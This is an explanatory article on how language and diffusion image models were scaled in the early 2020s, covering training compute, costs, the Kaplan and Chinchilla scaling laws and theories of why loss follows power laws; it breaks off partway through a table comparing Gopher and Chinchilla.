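# Scaling of language models and diffusion image models in the early 2020s, and what it implies for forecasting AI capabilities

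## What was scaled, and by how much?

Scaling means training a model with more parameters, more data and more computation while leaving the basic method largely unchanged. From about 2020, developers scaled both transformer language models, which produce text, and diffusion models, which produce images. Language models grew the most steeply. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. GPT-4 (2023) probably took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. The models also became far more capable, and many forecasts now extrapolate the growth in scale to predict future AI capabilities. Judging such forecasts requires knowing which quantities grew, and which figures come from developers and which from outside estimates.

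### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so they output 50,257 probabilities at each position. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

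The transformer, the type of neural network that does the predicting, is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step then transforms the result at each position separately. The parameters are the adjustable numbers in these steps, nearly all of them entries in large matrices, and their count, N, is the model's size. The network's width is how many numbers represent each token inside it. According to Kaplan and colleagues, N for a standard transformer is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The formula gives 174 billion parameters, almost exactly the advertised size.

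During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in some existing text, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. The loss measures the model's error. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 1/100 would have a loss of 4.6. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely options.

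Both measures are of little use unless the test text is held out, meaning absent from the training data. Brown and colleagues dropped several standard tests because GPT-3's training data contained them. They kept the Penn Treebank because it predates the modern internet. On that test, perplexity fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3, equivalent to a fall in loss from 3.58 to 3.02.

This stage of learning from a large body of text is called pretraining. Developers usually follow it with post-training, which shapes how the model behaves towards users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was pretrained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the feedback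 stage, and OpenAI concluded that its exam performance came mainly from pretraining. The size of the pretraining run is therefore a reasonable first measure of what went into models of this period.

### Removing noise

A diffusion model learns to clean up corrupted images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the approach could produce high-quality pictures, and their model goes by the paper's initials, DDPM. Training starts by adding random noise to a real image in 1,000 small steps, until only static remains. A formula gives the result at any step t directly:

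x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The training program picks an image and a step at random, feeds the noisy version to the network, and has it estimate ε. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise, subtracts a little of the estimated noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats this 1,000 times.

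DDPM didn't accept text prompts and could only produce new images, such as faces or churches, resembling those in its training set. Later systems such as OpenAI's *GLIDE* (2021) did accept them. GLIDE passes the caption through a transformer and feeds the output to the denoising network, so that each estimate of the noise depends on the words. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the caption's effect by estimating the noise both with and without the caption, then exaggerating the difference. According to *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024), GLIDE's developers found that classifier-free guidance gave better images than the main alternative in both human and automated evaluations.

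A diffusion model's loss measures errors in estimated noise, so it can't be meaningfully compared with a language model's loss. Researchers mostly judge image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, with lower scores being better.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, that a training run performs. For a transformer there is a convenient approximation:

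C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from following one token through the network. On the way forward each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, because it has to compute how the loss depends on the parameters and also on the intermediate results of every layer. That makes 4 more. Brown and colleagues apply the rule to GPT-3, with its exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and its 300 billion tokens:

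6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need ten years for this.

The rule omits the computation attention uses to compare tokens. For GPT-3, which processes at most 2,048 tokens at a time, this is about 1.4 percent of the forward pass according to Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, so omitting it makes little difference. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, including repeats, not the size of the dataset. GPT-3's training covered its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but less than half of its filtered web crawl. N should count only the parameters that are active for a given token, because "mixture-of-experts" models leave most of their parameters unused for each token. Google's Switch transformer had about 1.7 trillion parameters, yet Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates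 its training compute at about a quarter of GPT-3's.

Researchers still use the rule. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, used it to estimate compute where no figure had been published, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it unchanged.

### The language models

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
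| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of text | 1.9 × 10²¹ (outside estimate) |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion tokens | 5.76 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | about the same as Gopher |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion tokens | 2.53 × 10²⁴ (from 6ND) |
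| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (outside estimate) |

Both outside estimates come from Epoch AI. The figure for GPT-2's text comes from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), those for Gopher and Chinchilla from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), and those for PaLM from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute, citing competition and safety, and from then on the history of scaling at the frontier depends heavily on estimates.

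Estimates of training compute differ even for Gopher, whose details DeepMind published. Hoffmann and colleagues give 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 5.46 × 10²³, and Epoch AI gives 6.3 × 10²³, a spread of about 15 percent. Part of the disagreement is over the number of training tokens, 300 or 325 billion. The sources disagree more about Google's LaMDA, for which Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion training tokens and *Emergent Abilities* lists 674 billion. The estimate for GPT-4 could well be further off than any of the Gopher figures, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of several to change the overall picture, since the table spans a factor of 11,000.

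Developers increased parameters and training data at different rates. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the number of parameters grew 117-fold. Over the next two years developers built larger models but, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, trained most of them on roughly 300 billion tokens each. Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and it performed better. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of the resources used to train a model, and compute has become the usual measure.

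### The image models

Published figures for image models are less complete and use different units. The table lists three diffusion projects alongside DALL-E and Parti, which generate images as sequences of tokens, much as language models generate text.

| Model | Date | Method | Scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E (OpenAI) | January 2021 | transformer | 4.7 × 10²² FLOP | outside estimate |
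| ADM (OpenAI) | May 2021 | diffusion, no text prompt | 116 V100-days for its model of horse photographs | disclosed |
| GLIDE (OpenAI) | December 2021 | diffusion, text prompt | 3.5 billion parameters, plus 1.5 billion for enlarging the image | disclosed |
| Latent diffusion | December 2021 | diffusion on compressed images | one A100 chip for each model | disclosed |
| Parti (Google) | June 2022 | transformer, text prompt | 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP | outside estimate |

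The diffusion models were small compared with language models. GLIDE had 5 billion parameters, and 1.2 billion of the 3.5 billion in its main model processed the caption. In the same month, DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model 56 times as large. The gap in compute was even wider for ADM, the model in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), which took 116 V100-days to train. A V100-day is one day's work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. GPT-3 was also trained on V100s, and even at the chip's peak speed of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, its training would have taken about 29,000 V100-days, 250 times as many as ADM's. The transformer image models came closer to language models in compute. DALL-E used about a seventh as much as GPT-3, and Parti used more than GPT-3 but only a fifth as much as PaLM, a language model from two months earlier.

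ADM's results also show that early progress in image generation did not need more compute. On horse photographs, ADM reached a better FID (2.57) than StyleGAN2 (3.84), an older kind of image generator that had used slightly more compute (130 V100-days). *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) came close to ADM's quality with considerably less compute. Its method, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image, became the basis of Stable Diffusion in 2022. The single-chip figure applies to the research models, not to Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 and Imagen also appeared in 2022, followed by Stable Diffusion's larger successors, SDXL in 2023 and Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024.

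### How fast compute grew

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold over the whole period. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew 1,600-fold, or a little over 4× a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's interval. Larger runs may exist, since developers no longer publish the figures.

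Compute rose about 165-fold in the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, much faster than this trend, and nobody has kept up that pace since. A 2024 analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in compute for the largest language models slowed around mid-2020 to about 5× a year. Growth probably slowed because language models had started small and then caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. Anyone extrapolating from the GPT series alone in 2020 would have greatly overestimated later growth in compute.

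The same analysis checks its growth rates against GPT-4. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4× a year predicts a training run of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5× predicts 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 lies between them. Including GPT-4 in the data used to estimate the rates weakens this test. Epoch AI acknowledges that with only the data from before GPT-3, the plausible rates ran from about 3× to 7× a year. Those rates would have predicted between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a wide range that includes Epoch AI's estimate.

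More chips, longer runs and faster chips all contributed. For the period since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips in a frontier run grew by 1.69× a year, the length of the run by 1.53× and the speed of each chip by 1.41×. On a logarithmic scale that assigns about 40 percent of the growth to the number of chips, a third to training time and the rest to better hardware. (The product, about 3.6×, falls short of the 4.2× that Epoch AI measures directly for the same period, because the records for each factor cover different models.)

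Large models need many chips for memory as well as for speed. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, reports that the model's parameters and the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each of them took up 2.5 tebibytes. Each processor core had 16 gibibytes of memory, so holding the model took at least 160 cores. Clusters have since grown much larger. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3's two-week training run would take under two hours on xAI's Colossus supercomputer, and Lee (2025) calculates that the largest data center in 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month.

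### What it cost

Training cost rose more slowly than compute because a dollar bought more computation each year. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run cost $2 million for GPT-3 and $40 million for GPT-4 in 2023 dollars, a 20-fold increase in cost for a 67-fold increase in compute.

These are amortized costs. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) count only the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assume that chips lose about 28 percent of their value each year as better ones appear. They estimate that buying the hardware for GPT-4 outright would have cost $800 million, 20 times the amortized figure. The larger sum is closer to what a newcomer would have to raise. Neither figure includes salaries or the experiments that precede a final run. They also estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times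 the compute of the final run, and that research staff account for 29 to 49 percent of the total amortized cost.

They found that amortized training costs had grown by 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0× to 2.9×, and projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Spending has since exceeded that trend. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million, whereas growth of 2.4× a year from GPT-4 would have given about $300 million, and its dashboard now shows training costs rising by 3.5× a year.

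## How did researchers find that loss falls predictably with scale?

Researchers had measured how much small models gain from more data well before anyone spent millions of dollars on a single training run. The broadest early study came from Baidu, a Chinese technology company. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 50 years of GPU time to train models for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on datasets of many sizes. In all four areas, error on held-out data fell with dataset size along a smooth curve called a power law.

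Researchers shuffled a large dataset and drew samples from it, starting at around 0.1 percent of the whole and roughly doubling the size each time. For each sample, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on a fixed validation set, then plotted that error against the amount of data.

### Reading a power law

A power law relating the loss L to some measure of scale X, such as the number of training tokens, has the form

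L = (X_c / X)^α

Researchers fit two numbers to their experiments: the exponent α, which sets how steeply the loss falls, and the constant X_c. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = α log X_c − α log X

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Points that follow a power law therefore lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, meaning that equal distances along an axis represent equal ratios. Anywhere on the line, multiplying X by ten removes the same percentage of the loss. The gains shrink in absolute terms, because the percentage applies to a smaller loss each time, and every further step needs ten times the resources of the last.

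The exponent determines how much more data is needed to halve the loss. For image classification, Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.35, at which halving the loss takes about 7 times as much data. For language models that predict whole words, the exponent was 0.0656, and halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would require only 4 or 2 times as much data, and it did not explain why the measured values were so much smaller.

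The Baidu team compared three recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) on word prediction and found nearly identical exponents, although some networks had lower losses than others. In character prediction, switching the training algorithm cut the loss by about 5 percent and again left the exponent almost unchanged. On this evidence, a better method lowers the loss by about the same proportion at every dataset size, so a researcher could compare designs on small datasets and expect the winner to keep its advantage on large ones.

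The trend can hold only over a middle range of dataset sizes. A model trained on very little data does no better than guessing, and with enough data its loss should approach a floor set by noise and ambiguity in the data. Hestness and colleagues observed the guessing region in image classification, but reached the floor only in toy problems.

### Three laws for language models

The Baidu study was mainly about data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) varied model size and dataset size together, for both text and images. Kaplan and colleagues then added compute and covered a much wider range of scales using transformers.

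Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers the network works with. The researchers left these out because the trend was much cleaner without them. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, in datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. A typical run processed 131 billion tokens, so even the full dataset passed through the model more than five times. In the laws below, D is the size of the dataset, not counting repeats.

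| What limits the model | Fitted law | Conditions | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | ample data, training almost to convergence | loss falls 16% |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | large model, training stopped once held-out loss stops falling | loss falls 20% |
| Compute | L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP / C)^0.050 | ample data, best model size for each budget | loss falls 11% |

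The compute exponent of 0.050 includes a correction for batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments to its parameters. The team had used the same batch size throughout, which wasted some compute. Without the correction, the exponent was 0.057. They recommended the corrected law for predictions.

The last column of the table follows from the exponents. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. A thousand times the compute multiplies it by 0.71, a cut of about 29 percent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. These cuts look small partly because loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Cutting a loss of 3.0 by 29 percent, to 2.12, lowers perplexity from 20 to 8.4.

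Each law holds only while the other resources are plentiful. To describe what happens when both parameters and data are scarce, Kaplan and colleagues combined two of the laws:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

The formula reduces to the law for parameters when data is unlimited, because the second term disappears, and to the law for data when model size is unlimited, because the first term does. Fitting the formula to all the runs together gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³, slightly different from the values in the separate fits.

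For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2.2 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.62. Raising only the parameter count to 10 billion lowers the loss to 2.55, a 3 percent reduction, compared with 16 percent if data were unlimited. Raising the dataset to 22 billion tokens as well lowers the loss to 2.12. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 8 times as large needs about 5 times as much data to keep a shortage of data from limiting the improvement. The formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, where one pass through the data took only 40 parameter updates.

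The network's shape affected loss much less than its size did. The team varied the depth (number of layers) and width while keeping the number of parameters fixed. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a GPT-2 design with 48 narrower ones. Only models with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, clearly deviated from the trend.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the models were merely getting better at imitating pages popular on Reddit. They measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl without training on any of them. The loss was somewhat higher than on text like their training data, but it fell almost in parallel as model size increased. The trend therefore held across several kinds of ordinary written English.

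### GPT-3 and the extrapolated curve

GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in that study, so it tested the law well outside the range of the original experiments. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) write in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* that scaling laws also helped motivate building it. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and compared them with six much smaller ones. The loss followed a power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight deviation.

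Refitting the curve using the GPT-3 models changed it little. At GPT-3's training compute, the original law gives a loss of 1.76. The new fit, reported by Henighan and colleagues, has an exponent of 0.048 and gives 1.73. The comparison is inexact because GPT-3 had slightly different training text and could take in twice as much text at once. Henighan and colleagues estimated that these differences change the loss by less than about 2 percent, which is roughly the gap between the two losses.

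This was an impressive extrapolation of loss, but a less impressive forecast of the compute needed to reach a given loss, because the line is nearly flat. With an exponent of 0.050, a 2 percent error in loss is equivalent to an error of almost 50 percent in compute, so "slight" departures on these graphs can represent a lot of hardware.

### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues trained similar transformers on images, video, pictures paired with captions, and mathematics problems. Like DALL-E, these are not diffusion models, so the results do not automatically carry over to diffusion. For everything except text, the curves needed an extra constant:

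L = L_∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is model size or compute, and L_∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large x gets. For example, even a perfect model can't predict fair coin tosses, so its loss on them would stay at 0.69. If a sufficiently large transformer could model the data exactly, L_∞ would equal the data's entropy, or inherent unpredictability. The rest of the loss, which is reducible, would then measure how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

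| Data | Irreducible loss per token (compute fit) | Exponent for model size | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | too far away to estimate | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The exponents for text describe the whole loss, while the others describe only the reducible part, so the table doesn't show that text is harder to learn. The same form of law fits all these kinds of data, but its numbers vary widely. Even among images from the same collection, the exponent was lower at higher resolution, meaning that the reducible loss fell more slowly with scale.

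The tiny 8 × 8 images are the best evidence that the floor is real. Their irreducible loss is about 602 per image, and models with around a billion parameters came within a few units of it while still following the curve. But a fitted floor does not always reflect the data alone. Each mathematics problem has one correct answer, so the true entropy is zero, yet the fits gave a floor of 0.14 for compute and 0.28 for model size. The test problems were harder than the training problems, and a model may fail on harder problems for reasons unrelated to randomness.

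Scaling could still help when the loss was close to its floor. When Henighan and colleagues adapted their 32 × 32 image models to recognize objects, classification error kept falling as a power law with model size, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost stopped improving. The last small reductions in loss evidently reflected information that mattered for recognition.

### Why power laws appear

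Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. A theory could help forecasters judge when a trend should continue and what would end it. Researchers have since proposed several theories.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from geometry. An image may consist of thousands of numbers, but realistic images vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of those ways, d, is the intrinsic dimension of the data, and the surface on which the data lie is called a manifold. Suppose a network uses its N parameters to divide this surface into about N small regions. The argument then runs as follows:

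1. The width s of each region shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), because halving the width in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many regions.
2. Many networks approximate a smooth function by flat pieces, and the error of a flat piece is proportional to s².
3. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so to s⁴, which makes it proportional to N^(−4/d).

The theory predicts an exponent of about 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data. When d is high, the exponent is small and the power law holds over a wide range of model sizes, because a modest gain in resolution takes a huge increase in parameters. The theory also explains why different architectures have similar slopes, since d depends mostly on the data and the task.

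To test this, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks whose number of inputs they controlled. They estimated the dimension d independently, from the distances between neighboring points inside the trained students, and it closely matched 4/α. The agreement was poor for GPT-type language models, where an exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 but they measured at least 90. This mismatch is consistent with the theory, because a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests, which makes 4/d only a lower limit on the exponent. But that limit is well below the exponent measured for language, so the theory does not explain that exponent's value.

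Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a different explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network learns discrete skills, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^a, where a is greater than 1. A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors wherever it needs the others, and their combined frequency is proportional to 1/n^(a−1). If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss follows a power law with exponent a − 1. In this theory, individual abilities can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, because the loss combines many small gains.

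Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets built from separate skills. For real language models, they used the models' gradients (the directions in which training would adjust the parameters) to group predictions into apparent skills. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these groups roughly followed the power law that the theory requires. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, an exponent of 0.076 for model size implies one of about 0.07 for steps, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.76.

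Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, focus on the network's width, m. A language model must represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, using a few thousand numbers at each position. It can do this through superposition, storing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. When many directions share m dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. Overlapping features interfere with one another, and the loss from this interference is also proportional to 1/m.

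Liu and colleagues built a toy model that compresses up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and reconstructs them, with a setting that controls the amount of superposition. With weak superposition, the model stored only the most common features, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, much as in the theory of quanta. With strong superposition, the loss was close to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, for a wide range of frequency patterns. They then examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them, with loss falling roughly as 1/m. The superposition theory has been tested more directly on real language models than either of the other theories, and it predicts a specific exponent without requiring measurements of the data.

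Two factors can together explain why the exponent is 1 for width but only 0.076 for parameters. The first is that a transformer's parameter count grows faster than its width. If depth grows in proportion to width, N grows as m³, and 1/m becomes N^(−1/3). The second is the irreducible loss. If the reducible part falls with exponent 1/3 but makes up only a quarter of the total, the total loss falls with a local exponent of about 0.08, which is close to what Kaplan and colleagues found without subtracting the irreducible loss. Whether to subtract it also affects the theory based on dimension, because an exponent of 1/3 would imply a dimension of only about 12, even further from the 90 or more that Sharma and Kaplan measured. A theory that matches one published exponent may therefore have matched a result of the fitting method.

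Width explains only part of the fall in loss. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu divides the loss into parts due to width, depth and training. In Liu's account, depth helps mainly because many similar layers average out each other's errors. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention* (2026) points out that this account did not explain why the layers behave so similarly.

Mathematicians can solve simpler models exactly. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, studied a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. They derived its loss from its width, its vocabulary and how unevenly words are distributed, and their curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. Word frequencies follow a power law, but that doesn't by itself show that they cause the power law in the loss. *From Spectra to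 Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) uses another simplified model to show that the loss can fall faster than any power law when the data follow an exact one, and can follow a power law when the data do not. Since several mechanisms can produce a power law in the loss, observing one is only weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

### Outside the fitted range

Without an established theory, confidence in a scaling law rests mostly on how well it has extrapolated so far. Extrapolation can fail when the law omits a floor on the loss. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a pure power law to the smaller members of Pythia, an open family of language models, and used it to predict the loss of the larger ones. At 12 billion parameters, the predicted loss was too low by 0.50, which is a very large error for this measure. Adding one constant, which let the curve bend, cut the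 average error from 22 percent to 6 percent for one version of the training data and to 10 percent for another. A pure power law and a power law with a floor can look almost identical over a short range, but they diverge at the larger scales that forecasters most need to predict.

Current forms of the law include the floor and can be very accurate for short extrapolations. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted one to models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters at Meta. It predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout training to within 0.5 percent. They kept tokens per parameter constant and adjusted the training settings with scale by a fixed rule. The 7-billion-parameter model needed only about three times the compute of the largest model in the fit, a far shorter extrapolation than the one to GPT-3.

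That care over settings matters because a scaling law describes well-tuned training. When the loss of the Baidu team's language models began to exceed the trend line on larger datasets, adjusting the batch size and learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) usually closed much of the gap. A bend in the curve can mean that the data have little learnable structure left, or only that someone chose poor settings.

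The constants in these equations are also meaningful only for the setup that produced them. Loss is an average per token, and a tokenizer that splits text into longer tokens leaves more to predict in each one. If a new tokenizer raised the loss per token by 10 percent at every model size, the exponent of 0.076 would stay the same but N_c would become 3.5 times as large. Different training text changes the constants too. Losses from two developers are therefore comparable only if both developers use the same test text and correct for the tokenizer.

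Kaplan and colleagues' equations contradicted each other at large enough scales. They recommended using most of any increase in compute to train larger models, so the amount of data grew slowly. Their law for compute then predicted that loss would fall faster than their law for data allowed. The two predictions crossed at around 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way, and at least one of the trends had to break by then. That amount of compute was less than three times what GPT-3's training used, and Google exceeded it with PaLM in 2022. Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict in image models and suggested that the best balance between model size and data might change at larger scales.

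## How should compute be divided between model size and data?

Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer can spend a fixed amount of compute on a large model that processes few tokens or a small model that processes many. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their scaling laws that the optimal model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the optimal number of tokens in proportion to C^0.27. Their result implies that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

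"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." It argued that large models learn more from each token, and that the last stretch of training is a poor use of compute. As a model nears the lowest loss it can reach, further updates achieve little, and the same compute would achieve more in a bigger model. The paper recommended stopping while the loss was still about 10 percent above that minimum. It estimated that, compared with training to within 2 percent, this would require a model 2.7 times as large but 65 percent less compute to reach the same loss.

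According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024), this rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. But GPT-3 was smaller than it would have been under the rule, which gives roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters for GPT-3's training compute, depending on the correction for batch size. Later models grew with little change in data, so tokens per parameter fell from 1.7 for GPT-3 to 1.1 for Gopher and 0.5 for MT-NLG, a 2022 model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens.

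### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question with more than 400 training runs, using models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They suspected a flaw in how OpenAI's team had handled the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate on a schedule during training, which reduces the loss. OpenAI's team had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. That would make training on less data look worse than it was. DeepMind's team matched the schedule to the length of each run, then estimated the best split in three ways.

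In the first method, the team trained each of a fixed set of model sizes four times, with the longest training schedule 16 times the length of the shortest. They drew a smooth curve of loss against compute for each run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed by then. Power laws fitted to these values against compute gave an exponent of 0.50 for both model size and tokens.

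For the second method, they chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. The budget and the model size together determine the number of tokens. Plotted against model size, the final losses for one budget form a U-shaped "isoFLOP curve", because loss is higher when a model is too small or has seen too little text. They fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the optimal model size for that budget. They then fitted power laws relating the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens to compute, which gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

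The third method fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. At the best split, a developer gains nothing by making the model 1 percent larger and the data 1 percent smaller, so the two penalties must change by equal amounts:

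αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5. The team's fitted values gave 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

All three methods therefore implied that parameters and data should grow at nearly equal rates. The difference from OpenAI's rule widens with more compute. For a thousandfold increase, the model should be about 155 times as large under OpenAI's rule, but about 32 times as large under equal growth.

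Equal growth also means that the best number of tokens per parameter stays constant. The first method gave a ratio of about 20, with 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for 10 billion, and 21.2 trillion for 1 trillion. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, while the best number for a model of its size is 3.7 trillion according to the paper's table, or 4.2 trillion according to the paper's text.

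### Gopher against Chinchilla

Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher, was DeepMind's test of the result. The three methods put the best size for that budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the team chose the upper end. The published version of the third method's formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

and gives these predictions:

| Part of the loss | Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) |
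|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1.69 | 1.69 |
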